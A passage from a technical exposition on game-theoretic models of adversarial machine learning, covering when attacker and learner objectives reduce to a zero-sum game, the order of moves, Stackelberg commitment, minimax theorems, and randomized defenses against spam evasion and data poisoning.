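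*Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) restates another of Moulin and Vial's theorems, under which two games are positive affine transformations of each other if and only if each player ranks its own mixed strategies in the same order in both, whatever the opponent does. The table above shows that this wording is slightly too strong. In both games, the learner ranks θ2 above θ1 and the attacker ranks attacking above not attacking, yet no positive affine transformation connects the games. When one choice is always better than another, the size of the advantage can vary without changing the ranking.

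Papers also define strategic equivalence differently. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* allows rescaling, but *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) calls two games strategically equivalent only if they differ by added terms. The spam game with γ = 3 is equivalent to a zero-sum game under the first definition but not under the second. Anyone citing a result that a game is "not equivalent to a zero-sum game" should check which definition it uses.

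### Games that nearly pass

Games that fail the test differ in how far they are from being equivalent to a zero-sum game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, prove that every game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a game equivalent to a zero-sum game and a normalized common-interest game. In the common-interest game, both players always receive the same payoff, and that payoff averages zero over each player's choices. The result holds for both finite and continuous choices. Their definition of equivalence does not include rescaling, so the payoffs must first be put on a common scale.

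The size of the common-interest part limits the error from ignoring it. If that part always stays between −δ and δ, then at an equilibrium of the zero-sum part, neither player can gain more than 2δ in the full game by switching strategies.

In the failing spam game, multiplying the spammer's payoffs by 3 makes the common payoff 1.5 for heavy disguise against the narrow filter, −1.5 for heavy disguise against the broad filter, and ±0.75 otherwise. If both players follow the equilibrium of the zero-sum part, the learner can therefore gain at most 3 by switching in the full game, and the spammer at most 1 in the original units. In that equilibrium, the learner uses the narrow filter with probability 13/22, and the spammer uses light disguise with probability 10/11 and heavy disguise otherwise. The learner could actually gain about 0.64 by switching, and the spammer about 0.12.

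An exact solution may also be possible. Heyman's paper covers games that can be reduced to rank 1, meaning the two payoffs add up to a function of one player's choice times a function of the other's. Known algorithms solve such games in polynomial time. The failing spam game is one of them, because the extra cost appears only when the broad filter is paired with heavy disguise.

### Limits on what each player can choose

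The test compares the payoffs at all four corners of a block. All four combinations must therefore be possible, so neither player's options may depend on the other's choice. A game can pass the separability test and still break this rule.

Suppose a spam filter and a spammer compete for the capacity of one mail server. The learner takes a share θ for scanning, the attacker takes a share a for sending, and θ + a cannot exceed 1. Let both objectives be K = a − θ, which the learner minimizes and the attacker maximizes. The game passes the test because L − U is zero everywhere. But every split that uses the full capacity is an equilibrium, because neither player can take more while the other's share is fixed. K ranges from −1 to 1 across these equilibria, whereas all equilibria of an ordinary zero-sum game have the same value. The minimax is −1, because a learner who goes first takes all the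 capacity, and the maximin is 1, because an attacker who goes first does the same. In an ordinary zero-sum game, the minimax is never below the maximin.

A limit on only one player's choices does not prevent the two objectives from being merged. Yasodharan and Loiseau study a second version of their detection game in which the defender may use only decision rules whose false-alarm probability is at most ε. False alarms come from normal users, whose behaviour is fixed, so the attacker has no influence over which rules are allowed. The attacker would have influence if the defender had to meet the limit on training data that the attacker could poison.

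One way to handle a shared constraint is to allow every combination of choices and heavily penalize the forbidden ones. The penalty then depends on both players' choices, and the separability test can show whether it blocks the reduction.

### Logarithms and other changes of scale

Machine learning practitioners often replace a loss with its logarithm, since the same parameters minimize both. This is harmless with single choices because increasing functions of the payoffs preserve the equilibria, as Heyman and Gupta explain in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*. In the original spam example, where disguise costs 2, the learner can take the logarithm of its whole loss and the equilibrium is still the broad filter with disguised mail.

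Mixed strategies are more sensitive to taking logarithms, because players compare averages and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. In the worked example with θ1 and θ2, the equilibrium probability of an attack rises from 2/3 to 0.88 if the learner minimizes the expected logarithm of its loss instead. The logarithm shrinks the gap between the learner's two losses under attack (5 and 4) much more than the gap without an attack (0.5 and 2.5), so attacks must be more frequent to make the learner indifferent between θ1 and θ2.

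The test does not always catch this mistake. When the learner's loss is replaced by its logarithm, the worked example has only one block and still passes, but with γ = 0.61 instead of 1, which gives a different reduced game. The spam game with three kinds of mail fails, because its two blocks then give different ratios, 0.35 and 0.19.

Using log R − C is worse because it can change even the equilibria in which each player makes a single choice. In the original spam example, it makes plain mail the attacker's better option against both filters and moves the saddle point from the broad filter with disguised mail to the narrow filter with plain mail.

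A game is not necessarily zero-sum just because whatever is worse for the learner is better for the attacker. Suppose the attacker maximizes the expected value of R and the learner minimizes the expected value of log R. They rank individual outcomes in opposite order, but they can still prefer the same gamble. If one mixture gives R = 1 or R = 9 with equal probability and another always gives R = 4, the attacker prefers the first because its average R is 5. The learner also prefers the first, because its average log R is log 3, which is less than log 4. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that a game is zero-sum when the players' preferences are opposed over mixed strategies as well as single choices, in the sense that one player's payoff is a positive multiple of the other's loss, plus a constant.

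## Checking who moves first

The proof of the basic reduction assumes simultaneous play, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The players may choose days apart, as long as the second doesn't know what the first chose. In a game with commitment, one player (the leader) chooses first, and the other (the follower) sees that choice before responding.

The follower cannot change what the leader has already done, so adding a term that depends only on the leader's choice to the follower's objective does not change the follower's best response. Adding a term to the leader's objective can change the leader's best choice, even if the term depends only on the follower's response, because the leader influences that response. The basic reduction changes only the learner's objective, so it is exact when the learner follows and can fail when the learner leads.

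### The attacker moves first

Suppose the attacker alters the data and the learner then trains on the result. As in simultaneous play, the learner's best responses to each a are the same in both games. The attacker therefore earns the minimum of K(θ, a) over θ in both, and it chooses the a that makes this minimum largest. Ties between the learner's best responses do not affect the attacker, because settings that give the learner the same R also have the same K.

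In the running example with θ1, θ2 and an attack cost of 3, the attacker faces θ1 and earns 0.5 if it does nothing. If it attacks, the learner responds with θ2 and the attacker earns 1. The attacker therefore attacks, and the learner loses 4. Both players make the same choices in the reduced game.

Here we need to solve for the maximin of K. The minimax has the same value only if K has a saddle point. In the example, the maximin over single choices is 1 and the minimax is 2. The minimax also selects θ1, which is the wrong response to an attack.

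When the attacker moves first, penalties that only the learner bears, such as a regularizer ψ(θ), can break the reduction. The reduction adds ψ(θ) to the attacker's objective, and the attacker can influence θ through the learner's response. Suppose θ2 carries a penalty of 0.5 and an attack costs 3.7. The learner would still answer an attack with θ2, so the attacker would earn 4 − 3.7 = 0.3 by attacking and 0.5 by doing nothing, and would therefore do nothing. In the reduced game, attacking is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the attacker would attack, which is the wrong solution to the original game.

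### The learner moves first

Let a(θ) be the attacker's best response to θ. A learner who leads should minimize R(θ, a(θ)), but minimax on K minimizes

R(θ, a(θ)) − C(a(θ)).

The subtracted cost now varies with θ. Minimax on K counts the attacker's cost as a gain for the learner, so it favours models that lead the attacker to choose high-cost attacks.

In the running example, the largest K is 2 for θ1 and 2.5 for θ2, so minimax selects θ1. The attacker then attacks, and the learner loses 5. If the learner had committed to θ2, the attacker would have done nothing, and the learner would have lost only 2.5.

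The size of this mistake has a limit. Let θ̂ be the minimax choice and θ* the best commitment. The largest K is no higher for θ̂ than for θ*, and each model's loss is its largest K plus the cost of the attack it provokes. Therefore

loss of θ̂ − loss of θ* ≤ C(a(θ̂)) − C(a(θ*)).

In the example, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 3. The inequality also implies that if the attacker's best response to the minimax choice is to do nothing, that choice is optimal for a learner who moves first.

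The same error occurs with continuous choices. Suppose the learner picks a weight w, the attacker picks a shift δ with a penalty of δ²/2, and R = (w − 1)² + wδ. The attacker's best response is δ = w, so the learner's loss is (w − 1)² + w². Minimax on K instead minimizes (w − 1)² + w²/2, which counts only half the damage. It gives w = 2/3, the simultaneous equilibrium, with a loss of 0.56. The best commitment is w = 1/2, with a loss of 0.50.

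When the learner moves first, the reduction is exact if the attack cost is the same for every available attack. This includes worst-case models that limit attacks instead of assigning them costs. In these models, K equals R, and the learner may add its own penalties because the attacker moves second.

### Committing to a mixed strategy

A learner that moves first can also commit to probabilities. Suppose it uses θ1 with probability p, and the attacker knows p but not which setting will come up. The attacker earns 2.5 − 2p by doing nothing and 1 + p by attacking, so it attacks if p is above 1/2. The learner then loses 4 + p, which is more than 4.5. If p is below 1/2, the attacker does nothing and the learner loses 2.5 − 2p. At p = 0.49, the learner loses 1.52, compared with 3.5 in simultaneous play.

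When the learner commits first, its probabilities are almost the same as in simultaneous play, but the attacker's behaviour is very different. In simultaneous play, the attacker has to attack two thirds of the time, because otherwise the learner would switch to a single setting. A committed learner cannot switch, so the attacker takes its better option.

| Order of moves | Choices | Learner's loss | Does the reduced game give the right choices? |
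|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | θ1 with probability 1/2, attack with probability 2/3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Attacker first | Attack, then θ2 | 4 | Yes |
| Learner first, single choice | θ2, then no attack | 2.5 | No, it selects θ1, which loses 5 |
| Learner first, mixed strategy | θ1 with probability just under 1/2, then no attack | Just over 1.5 | Only if the attacker breaks a tie in the learner's favour |

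The last row depends on a tie because minimax on K selects p = 1/2 exactly, where both options earn the attacker 1.5. The learner loses 1.5 if the attacker does nothing and 4.5 if it attacks. Papers handle such ties differently. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, since the leader can usually make the follower strictly prefer the right option by changing its strategy slightly. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) assumes that the attacker chooses whichever of its best responses is worst for the learner. Under that rule, the example has no best commitment, because the learner can bring its loss as close to 1.5 as it likes but never reach 1.5. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that someone who is indifferent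 leaves their data unchanged.

The learner should stay some distance from the tie, because its estimate of the attack cost may be wrong. At p = 0.49, the commitment deters the attack only if the attack costs at least 2.97. At p = 0.4, the learner loses 1.7 instead of 1.52, but the commitment deters any attack that costs at least 2.7.

The attacker must also not see the outcome of the random draw. If it can test which setting is in use, it attacks only when the learner uses θ1, and a learner who uses θ1 and θ2 equally often loses 3.75 on average. That learner would lose only 2.5 by openly using θ2 every time. Similarly, an attacker who moves first by poisoning data cannot benefit from randomizing if the learner trains on the resulting data.

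Even when the learner can use mixed strategies, minimax on K can be far from the best commitment. Suppose the learner loses 0 with θ1 if there is no attack and 5 if there is one, the corresponding losses with θ2 are 3 and 5.5, and an attack still costs 3. θ1 is better for the learner whatever the attacker does, so both simultaneous play and minimax on K select it. The attacker then attacks, and the learner loses 5. If the learner instead commits to θ2 with a probability slightly above 0.8, the attacker does better by doing nothing, and the learner loses about 2.4. Using the worse model most of the time reduces the learner's loss because it deters the attack.

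### What leading is worth

A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in simultaneous play, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader can always commit to its Nash strategy, and the follower will then pick a best response that is at least as good for the leader as the one in the equilibrium. The main result of *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) is the stronger claim that the leader's equilibrium payoffs from commitment are also at least as high as its payoffs in any correlated equilibrium.

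According to *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games, meaning those whose payoffs contain no special coincidences. In the running example, the learner's only equilibrium loss is 1.5. If the attacker attacked at the tie, p = 1/2, the learner would want the largest p below 1/2, which does not exist. So in equilibrium the attacker must do nothing at the tie.

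The guarantee does not cover a leader who can commit only to a single choice. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player who has to show a coin first always loses. If that player could flip the coin and hide the result until the opponent had chosen, they would break even on average.

No commitment in an attacker–learner game can bring the learner's loss below V, the value of the reduced game in mixed strategies. Whatever the learner commits to, the attacker can earn at least V, and the learner's loss is never less than the attacker's payoff. In the running example, the learner's loss equals V because the attacker's best response has zero cost.

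### When commitment and equilibrium strategies coincide

A learner often does not know whether the attacker can see its choice. Korzhyk and colleagues studied this problem in security games, in which a defender has limited resources to protect a set of targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Police used a system based on such games to place checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and the US air marshals used another to choose which flights to guard.

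Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. The defender can then play its commitment strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The condition holds at the airport, where each resource covers a single target, but it does not naturally hold for air marshals, who must fly complete round trips.

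One of their counterexamples has four targets and one guard, who must protect either the first two together or the last two together. The attacker is interested only in the first two. In simultaneous play, the guard always protects the first pair, the attacker hits the second target, and the defender gets −2. A defender who moves first protects that pair half the time. This makes the first target as attractive to the attacker as the second, and the defender, who prefers an attack on the first, gets 9.5. If the guard could protect the second target alone, the defender would not need to leave the pair exposed.

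In experiments with scheduling restrictions, the commitment strategy almost always remained a Nash strategy. It often did not when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

These games are not always strategically zero-sum, so they can fail the separability test, but minimax still gives the defender's strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which preserves the defender's equilibrium strategies but changes the attacker's. Suppose three targets are each worth 1 to the attacker if unguarded, and the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching the attacker at the first, second or third. The defender guards each target with probability 1/3 in both games. The attacker attacks each target with probability 1/3 in the zero-sum version, but with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 in the original.

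A learner who can audit only a few of its data sources is in a similar position if the attacker poisons exactly one source and an audit always helps. The theorem does not automatically apply if the attacker can choose not to attack, or if the learner chooses among general models. In the last example with θ1 and θ2, the best commitment uses θ2 most of the time, while the only Nash strategy never uses it.

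The two kinds of play also require different knowledge. A learner who leads needs to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only has to see what the learner has committed to. In simultaneous play, the attacker has to work out the learner's strategy from the learner's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues consider this requirement much harder to justify in practice.

### Stackelberg prediction games

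Brückner and Scheffer applied the learner-first order to spam filtering. In their model, the learner publishes a filter, and the senders then change their messages, with a penalty that grows with the square of how far each message is moved. Each side has its own loss function. The learner must solve one optimization problem inside another. This is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

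Working out the senders' response first simplifies the problem. If the senders' loss is smooth and convex and the message features can take any values, each message has one best new position. The message moves there along the filter's weight vector w, by an amount τ that satisfies a single equation. The learner can then optimize over w and one τ per message, with these equations as constraints. Standard solvers can find a local optimum, though not necessarily the best one.

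One version of Brückner and Scheffer's game has the same payoffs as the basic reduction, with the senders maximizing the learner's loss minus the cost of changing the messages. Brückner and Scheffer replace this cost with a fixed distance for each message and describe the two formulations as equivalent. For a single filter, some distance gives the same attack, but that distance generally changes with the filter. In the example with weight w, the attacker's best shift is w, so no fixed distance gives the best attack for every w. Fixing the distance in advance therefore creates a different game with no attack cost, and minimax is valid for it.

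Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old mail from four collections and tested them on later mail. The version with a logistic loss for the senders did significantly better than a filter based on simultaneous play in 16 pairwise comparisons and significantly worse in 14. The version that used the learner's own loss did better than the simultaneous-play filter in 2 comparisons and worse in 57. The assumed objective therefore mattered much more than the assumed order of moves. But the spammers who wrote this mail had never seen these filters, so the experiment could not measure the value of a commitment.

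When both sides use squared losses, the learner-first problem can be solved to global optimality. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* considers an attacker who wants each prediction to equal a target z and incurs a penalty of γ times the squared change in the data. After the attack, the prediction is a weighted average of the original prediction and z. The weight on z grows with the squared length of the parameter vector w divided by γ, so large parameters make the model easier to manipulate. A change of variables turns the learner's problem into a least-squares problem on a sphere, which the algorithm solves with one matrix factorization and a series of quick updates.

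### Matching the order to the application

Poisoning usually puts the attacker first, because the attacker alters the data before the learner trains on them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the standard formulation, with the attacker's problem as the outer level and the learner's training as the inner level. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) also makes the attacker the leader. Brückner and Scheffer object that this order contradicts the intuition behind adversarial learning, since the learner only has to train on data it can already see. Their objection makes sense for evasion, but in poisoning the learner does train on data the attacker has already altered.

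The right order does not guarantee that the objectives can be merged. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) let the attacker add a fixed number of training points with labels set in advance. The learner minimizes its loss on all the points plus a regularizer, while the attacker maximizes the loss on the clean points alone. The loss on the added points depends on both players' choices, so subtracting one objective from the other leaves a non-separable term. The regularizer does help in this order of play, because it gives the learner exactly one best model for each poisoned dataset and the attacker does not have to consider ties.

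Even in poisoning, publishing a training procedure or data filter commits the learner to it. The filter then comes first, followed by the attack and then training. For each filter, the last two steps form an attacker-first game, and K gives the right choices. But to compare filters, the learner has to add the attack cost back. In the running example, the attacker-first game has K = 1 and a loss of 4. Suppose a filter blocked every attack but discarded so much clean data that the loss was 2. K would then also be 2, so a learner comparing filters by K would reject this one, even though it halves the loss.

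In evasion, the learner usually moves first, because the attacker changes its inputs after the model is in use. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, an applicant sees a published classifier and can change their data at a cost. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2, so applicants make a change only if it costs less than 2. For example, suppose a school wants students with a true score above 10, and each extra point costs 1 to fake. If the school sets the pass mark at 12, exactly the students with true scores above 10 can reach it for less than 2. Hardt and colleagues give efficient algorithms for a class of costs they call separable. The term describes the cost of moving between two data points and is unrelated to whether the learner's and attacker's objectives can be merged.

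Simultaneous play models evasion better when the attacker knows little about the current filter. Brückner and colleagues note that email providers and credit card companies do not fully disclose their security measures, so a model in which the attacker sees everything is usually too pessimistic. But an attacker who can probe the filter gradually becomes a follower.

### Repeated play

The order of moves can also depend on how often each side updates. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) give the example of a spam filter that stays in place for months. Spammers can adapt to it, so the learner leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to anticipate its response, so they lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, if the difference in speed is large enough, natural learning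 methods converge to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. They also describe a logistic regression problem in which both sides prefer the learner to follow. This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir, who compare leading with simultaneous play rather than with following.

If both players fix their whole sequence of moves in advance, total attack cost depends only on the attacker's sequence, and the reduction still works. But players usually react to each other. For example, an attacker might attack only when the previous model was θ1, so the learner's choice today would affect tomorrow's attack cost. The learner's regret is still the same in the original and reduced games, but it compares models against the attacks that actually happened, so it doesn't account for attacks that a different model would have prevented.

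The learner's current model can also directly change the cost of later attacks. If a strict filter gets a spammer's addresses blacklisted, the spammer has to buy new ones before the next attack. That cost depends on the learner's earlier choice, so the reduction can fail even when both players fix their moves in advance.

Threats cause a further problem because they depend on payoff levels, which the reduction changes. Suppose the running example repeats with no known last round, and both players see each other's past moves. The learner uses θ2, the attacker does nothing, and if either player deviates, both play the one-shot equilibrium from then on. The learner loses 2.5 per round. Switching to θ1 would reduce its loss by 2 once, but it would then lose 3.5 in every later round. The threat therefore keeps the learner on θ2 if the learner weights each round at least two thirds as much as the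 one before. The attacker has no reason to deviate, since doing nothing is already its best response to θ2. In the reduced game, switching to the one-shot equilibrium would lower the learner's loss from 2.5 to 1.5, so the learner would benefit if the threat were carried out.

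## Finding a saddle point, and what to do when there is none

Merging the two objectives produces a zero-sum game, which may have no saddle point in single choices. In the running example with θ1 and θ2, the maximin and minimax over single choices are 1 and 2, so no such saddle point exists.

The maximin is never larger than the minimax. For any parameters θ̂ and any modification â,

min over θ of K(θ, â) ≤ K(θ̂, â) ≤ max over a of K(θ̂, a).

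The left side is what the attacker is sure to get with â, and the right side is the most the learner can face with θ̂. Their difference is the duality gap of the pair (θ̂, â), which is zero exactly when the pair is a saddle point.

### Three minimax theorems

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) restates it for functions that are linear in each of two probability distributions over finite sets. Expected K is such a function, so every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

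Sion's theorem covers games in which the players have infinitely many choices, and it does not require them to randomize. It has four conditions.

- Each player's set of choices is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. At least one of the sets is also compact, which for a finite number of parameters means closed and bounded.
- K is quasi-convex in θ: for every a and every number t, the settings with K(θ, a) ≤ t form a convex set. Every convex function has this property.
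- K is quasi-concave in a: for every θ and t, the modifications with K(θ, a) ≥ t form a convex set. Every concave function has this property.
- If K jumps as θ varies, it takes the lower value at the jump. If K jumps as a varies, it takes the higher value. Continuous functions pass automatically.

If the minimax and maximin are equal and both players' strategy sets are compact, there is a saddle point. If only one set is compact, the other player may have no best choice. For example, when logistic regression is trained on perfectly separable data, scaling up weights that separate the data always lowers the loss, so there is no minimum. Adding a regularizer or capping the weights solves this.

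If K is convex in θ, the learner doesn't need to randomize, because the midpoint between two settings does at least as well as a coin flip between them, whatever the attacker does. The learner in the running example has no midpoint between θ1 and θ2 to choose, so it has to randomize between them.

The condition on jumps matters too. In Sion's counterexample, each player picks a number from 0 to 1. K is 0 if the learner picks 0 and the attacker's number is below 1/2, or if the learner picks 1 and the attacker's number is at least 1/2. Otherwise K is 1. The game meets every other condition, but whoever moves second wins, so the maximin is 0 and the minimax is 1. If both players randomize, the value is 1/2.

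Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed without assuming convexity that an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists if both players' sets of choices are compact and their payoffs are continuous. The result also holds for nonzero-sum games. It covers a neural network with bounded weights and a continuous loss, provided the set of attacks is compact and the attack costs are continuous.

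A version of the theorem for zero-sum games also allows jumps if K takes the higher value at every jump. That covers a fixed charge for any attack, and an error count that treats ties as errors. The learner may then have no optimal strategy, only strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal. With other kinds of jumps, there can be a gap between what the two players can guarantee, even if they randomize. Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 1, where one player can guarantee only 1/3 and the other can hold the payoff down only to 3/7.

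| Theorem | Choices | Condition on K | Equilibrium in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Finite | None | Mixed strategies |
| Sion | Convex and compact | Convex in θ, concave in a and continuous, or the weaker conditions above | Single choices |
| Glicksberg | Compact | Continuous | Mixed strategies |

### A worked example with squared loss

Suppose the learner predicts a number w and the attacker places a data point δ, both between −1 and 1. The learner's loss is (w − δ)², and moving the point away from its true position, 0, costs the attacker cδ². Then

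K = (w − δ)² − cδ² = w² − 2wδ + (1 − c)δ².

K is always convex in w. Its second derivative in δ is 2(1 − c), so it is concave in δ only when c ≥ 1.

If c is above 1, K is concave in δ and the saddle point is w = δ = 0. If the attacker plays δ = 0, then K = w², and the learner does best with w = 0. If the learner plays w = 0, then K = (1 − c)δ², which is negative for every δ except 0, so the attacker does best by doing nothing, and V is 0.

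If c is between 0 and 1, K is convex in δ, so the attacker prefers one of the endpoints. The learner's worst case is (1 + |w|)² − c, which is smallest at w = 0, so the minimax is 1 − c. If the attacker moves first, the learner sets w = δ, which makes K equal to −cδ². The attacker therefore does best with δ = 0, and the maximin is 0. Because this is less than 1 − c, no pair of single choices is an equilibrium.

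An attacker who picks −1 or 1 with equal probability closes the gap. Expected K is then w² + 1 − c, so the learner's best response is w = 0. Against w = 0, no point gives the attacker more than 1 − c, so these strategies form an equilibrium with V = 1 − c.

Only the attacker has to randomize here, and the same is true whenever both players' choice sets are compact, the learner's set is convex, and K is continuous and convex in θ. If the attacker uses a distribution q, expected K is convex in θ and linear in q, so Sion's theorem applies to the game between θ and q. With d parameters, the attacker needs to mix at most d + 1 attacks.

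In such games, solving the ordinary minimax problem over single choices gives the learner the right θ even when no saddle point exists among them. But the attack it returns is not the attacker's equilibrium strategy. In the example, a solver might return w = 0 with δ = 1, which is not an equilibrium because a learner who expected δ = 1 would predict 1.

### How much the attack cost must curve

Other common losses, such as the logistic and hinge losses, cause the same difficulty as the squared loss in the example. A linear model with weight vector w scores an input x by the product w·x, and all three losses are convex in that score. They are therefore convex in w, which suits the learner's side of Sion's theorem, but also convex in x, which is the opposite of what the attacker's side requires. K is not concave in the attack unless the attack cost curves enough to offset this.

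Suppose the attacker shifts an input by a vector δ at a cost of c‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift.

| Loss | K is concave in δ if |
|---|---|
| Squared | c ≥ ‖w‖² for every w the learner may use |
| Logistic | c ≥ ‖w‖²/8 for every w the learner may use |
| Hinge | No c is large enough if an attack can push an input across the hinge's kink |

A small shift does more damage when the weights are larger, so the required cost grows with the weights. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has a sudden change of slope that no smooth cost can offset. A cost proportional to the distance moved does not help much with any of these losses, because it has no curvature except at zero. In the earlier example with R = (w − 1)² + wδ, the damage was linear in δ, so any quadratic cost was enough.

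These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the attacker's penalty in the squared-loss example is a constant of at least 1 for any move, instead of cδ², then K is not concave in δ. But w = δ = 0 is still a saddle point, because no move gains the attacker more than the penalty.

One remedy is to add a term to the attack cost that makes it curve more. If this extra cost is never more than ε, then at a saddle point of the altered game the attacker can gain at most ε by switching in the true game, and the learner can gain nothing. For example, when c = 0.8, adding 0.2δ² to the cost makes w = δ = 0 a saddle point, and the attacker's largest possible gain in the true game is exactly 0.2.

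### Randomized classifiers and attacks

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied evasion attacks with an objective of the same form as K. Their objective is the classifier's error rate minus λ times a penalty for changing inputs, with λ between 0 and 1. The penalty is the share of inputs changed in one version and the average distance moved in another. They proved that neither version has an equilibrium in which both players choose without randomizing.

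When the attacker is penalized for the share of inputs it changes, it moves only the correctly classified inputs that it can push over the classifier's boundary, and it moves them just across. This leaves a strip beside the boundary with no inputs from one class, so the classifier does better by assigning the strip to the other class. The old attack is then no longer the best one.

The restriction on λ matters for this version because, if λ were 1 or more, the penalty for changing an input would be at least as large as the attacker's gain from any error the change could cause. Not attacking would then always be a best response, and the best classifier for clean data would be part of a saddle point, as in the squared-loss example with c above 1. An equilibrium can also exist when attacks carry no penalty. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped classes, where the attacker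 pushes every point as far as it can towards the boundary and the best boundary does not move.

They also proved that for any single classifier, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst case. Their method draws one classifier from the mixture at random for each input. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their mixture kept 55% accuracy under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the standard method of training on attacked inputs. Ensembles that take a majority vote lack this advantage because they always give the same answer for the same input, so the attacker can target them like a single classifier.

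The attacker may need to randomize as well. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues give a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). Half the inputs have label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. Each is wrong a quarter of the time without an attack and always wrong under attack.

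A coin flip between the two classifiers lowers the error rate under attack to 3/4, because moving an input left from 0 fools only one of them and moving it right fools only the other. If the attacker always moved these inputs right, the learner could switch to the classifier that this move does not fool and lower the error rate to 1/2, so the attacker has to flip a coin too.

How much randomizing helps depends on which single models are available, and in this comparison the learner has only those two classifiers. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong exactly half the time, and no mixture can do better, because the attacker can move every input to 0, where the classes look the same.

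The main theorem of Meunier and colleagues is more general. It shows that the minimax and maximin are equal when both players can randomize, for any bounded loss that takes the higher value where it jumps as the input changes. The attacker has an optimal strategy, but the learner may only be able to approach the optimal value. In their setting, the attacker can move each input only a limited distance and has no attack cost. The argument also works with an attack cost averaged over inputs, because expected K is still linear in each player's distribution. The cost must take the lower value where it jumps, as a fixed charge per changed input does.

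*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) considers a learner who discards training points too far from the centre of the data. Poisoned points do more damage the farther out they are, so the attacker places them just inside the filter's radius. The learner then tightens the filter to remove them, and the attacker moves them inwards again. When tightening would discard too much genuine data, the learner stops filtering, and the cycle repeats. According to the abstract, the paper proves that no pure-strategy equilibrium exists, but the proposition is only that one is "very unlikely", because the proof leaves open a rare borderline case.

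At a mixed equilibrium, the learner uses at least two radii, and all of them must be equally attractive to the attacker. Ou and Samavi define a radius's attractiveness as the damage done by points at that radius times the probability that the filter is at least that wide. Suppose there are two filters. Points just inside the wide one do 10 units of damage if they survive, points just inside the narrow one do 4, and the narrow filter discards genuine data worth 3.

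| | Points far out | Points close in |
|---|---|---|
| Wide filter | 10 | 4 |
| Narrow filter | 3 | 7 |

The learner uses the wide filter with probability p = 0.4, which solves 10p = 4. The attacker places the points far out with probability 0.3. The value of the game is 5.8, compared with a worst case of 7 for the narrow filter alone. The learner must keep secret which filter it has drawn until the attacker has placed the points.

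*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) adds randomization to the nonzero-sum prediction games of Brückner and colleagues. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution, from which the learner's model or the attacker's altered data is drawn. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, the resulting classifiers had a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, even against attacks they were not designed for.

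Choosing from a fixed family of distributions is more restrictive than choosing any distribution, so an equilibrium may still not exist. Rota Bulò and colleagues prove that one does if each player's expected cost is continuous and is quasi-convex in that player's own parameters. An equilibrium can fail to exist in the squared-loss example if the attacker chooses only the average position t of its point, and noise with variance s² is added to it. Expected K is then (w − t)² − ct² + (1 − c)s². The noise only adds a constant to the original K, so there is still no equilibrium for c below 1. An equilibrium would require the attacker to randomize between two separate points, which it cannot do by adding noise around one point.

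They also give conditions for a unique equilibrium, which require each player's own curvature to outweigh the interaction between the players. In a game that passes the separability test, the interaction terms cancel after rescaling, so it is enough for K to be strictly convex in θ and strictly concave in a, as it is in the squared-loss example when c is above 1.

### Solving finite games by linear programming

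A linear program minimizes or maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. In a finite reduced game, let pᵢ be the probability that the learner uses θᵢ. The learner chooses these probabilities and a number v to

minimize v, subject to Σᵢ pᵢ K(θᵢ, aⱼ) ≤ v for every attack aⱼ,

with the probabilities nonnegative and adding up to 1. The smallest possible v is the value V. Every linear program has a dual, a second program built from the same numbers, and here the dual gives the attacker's probabilities.

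In the spam game with γ = 3, let p be the probability of the narrow filter. The constraints are 12 − 6p ≤ v for plain mail, 9 ≤ v for light disguise and 6 + 12p ≤ v for heavy disguise. The smallest v is 10, at p = 1/3. Light disguise earns the spammer's side only 9, so it has probability zero at equilibrium.

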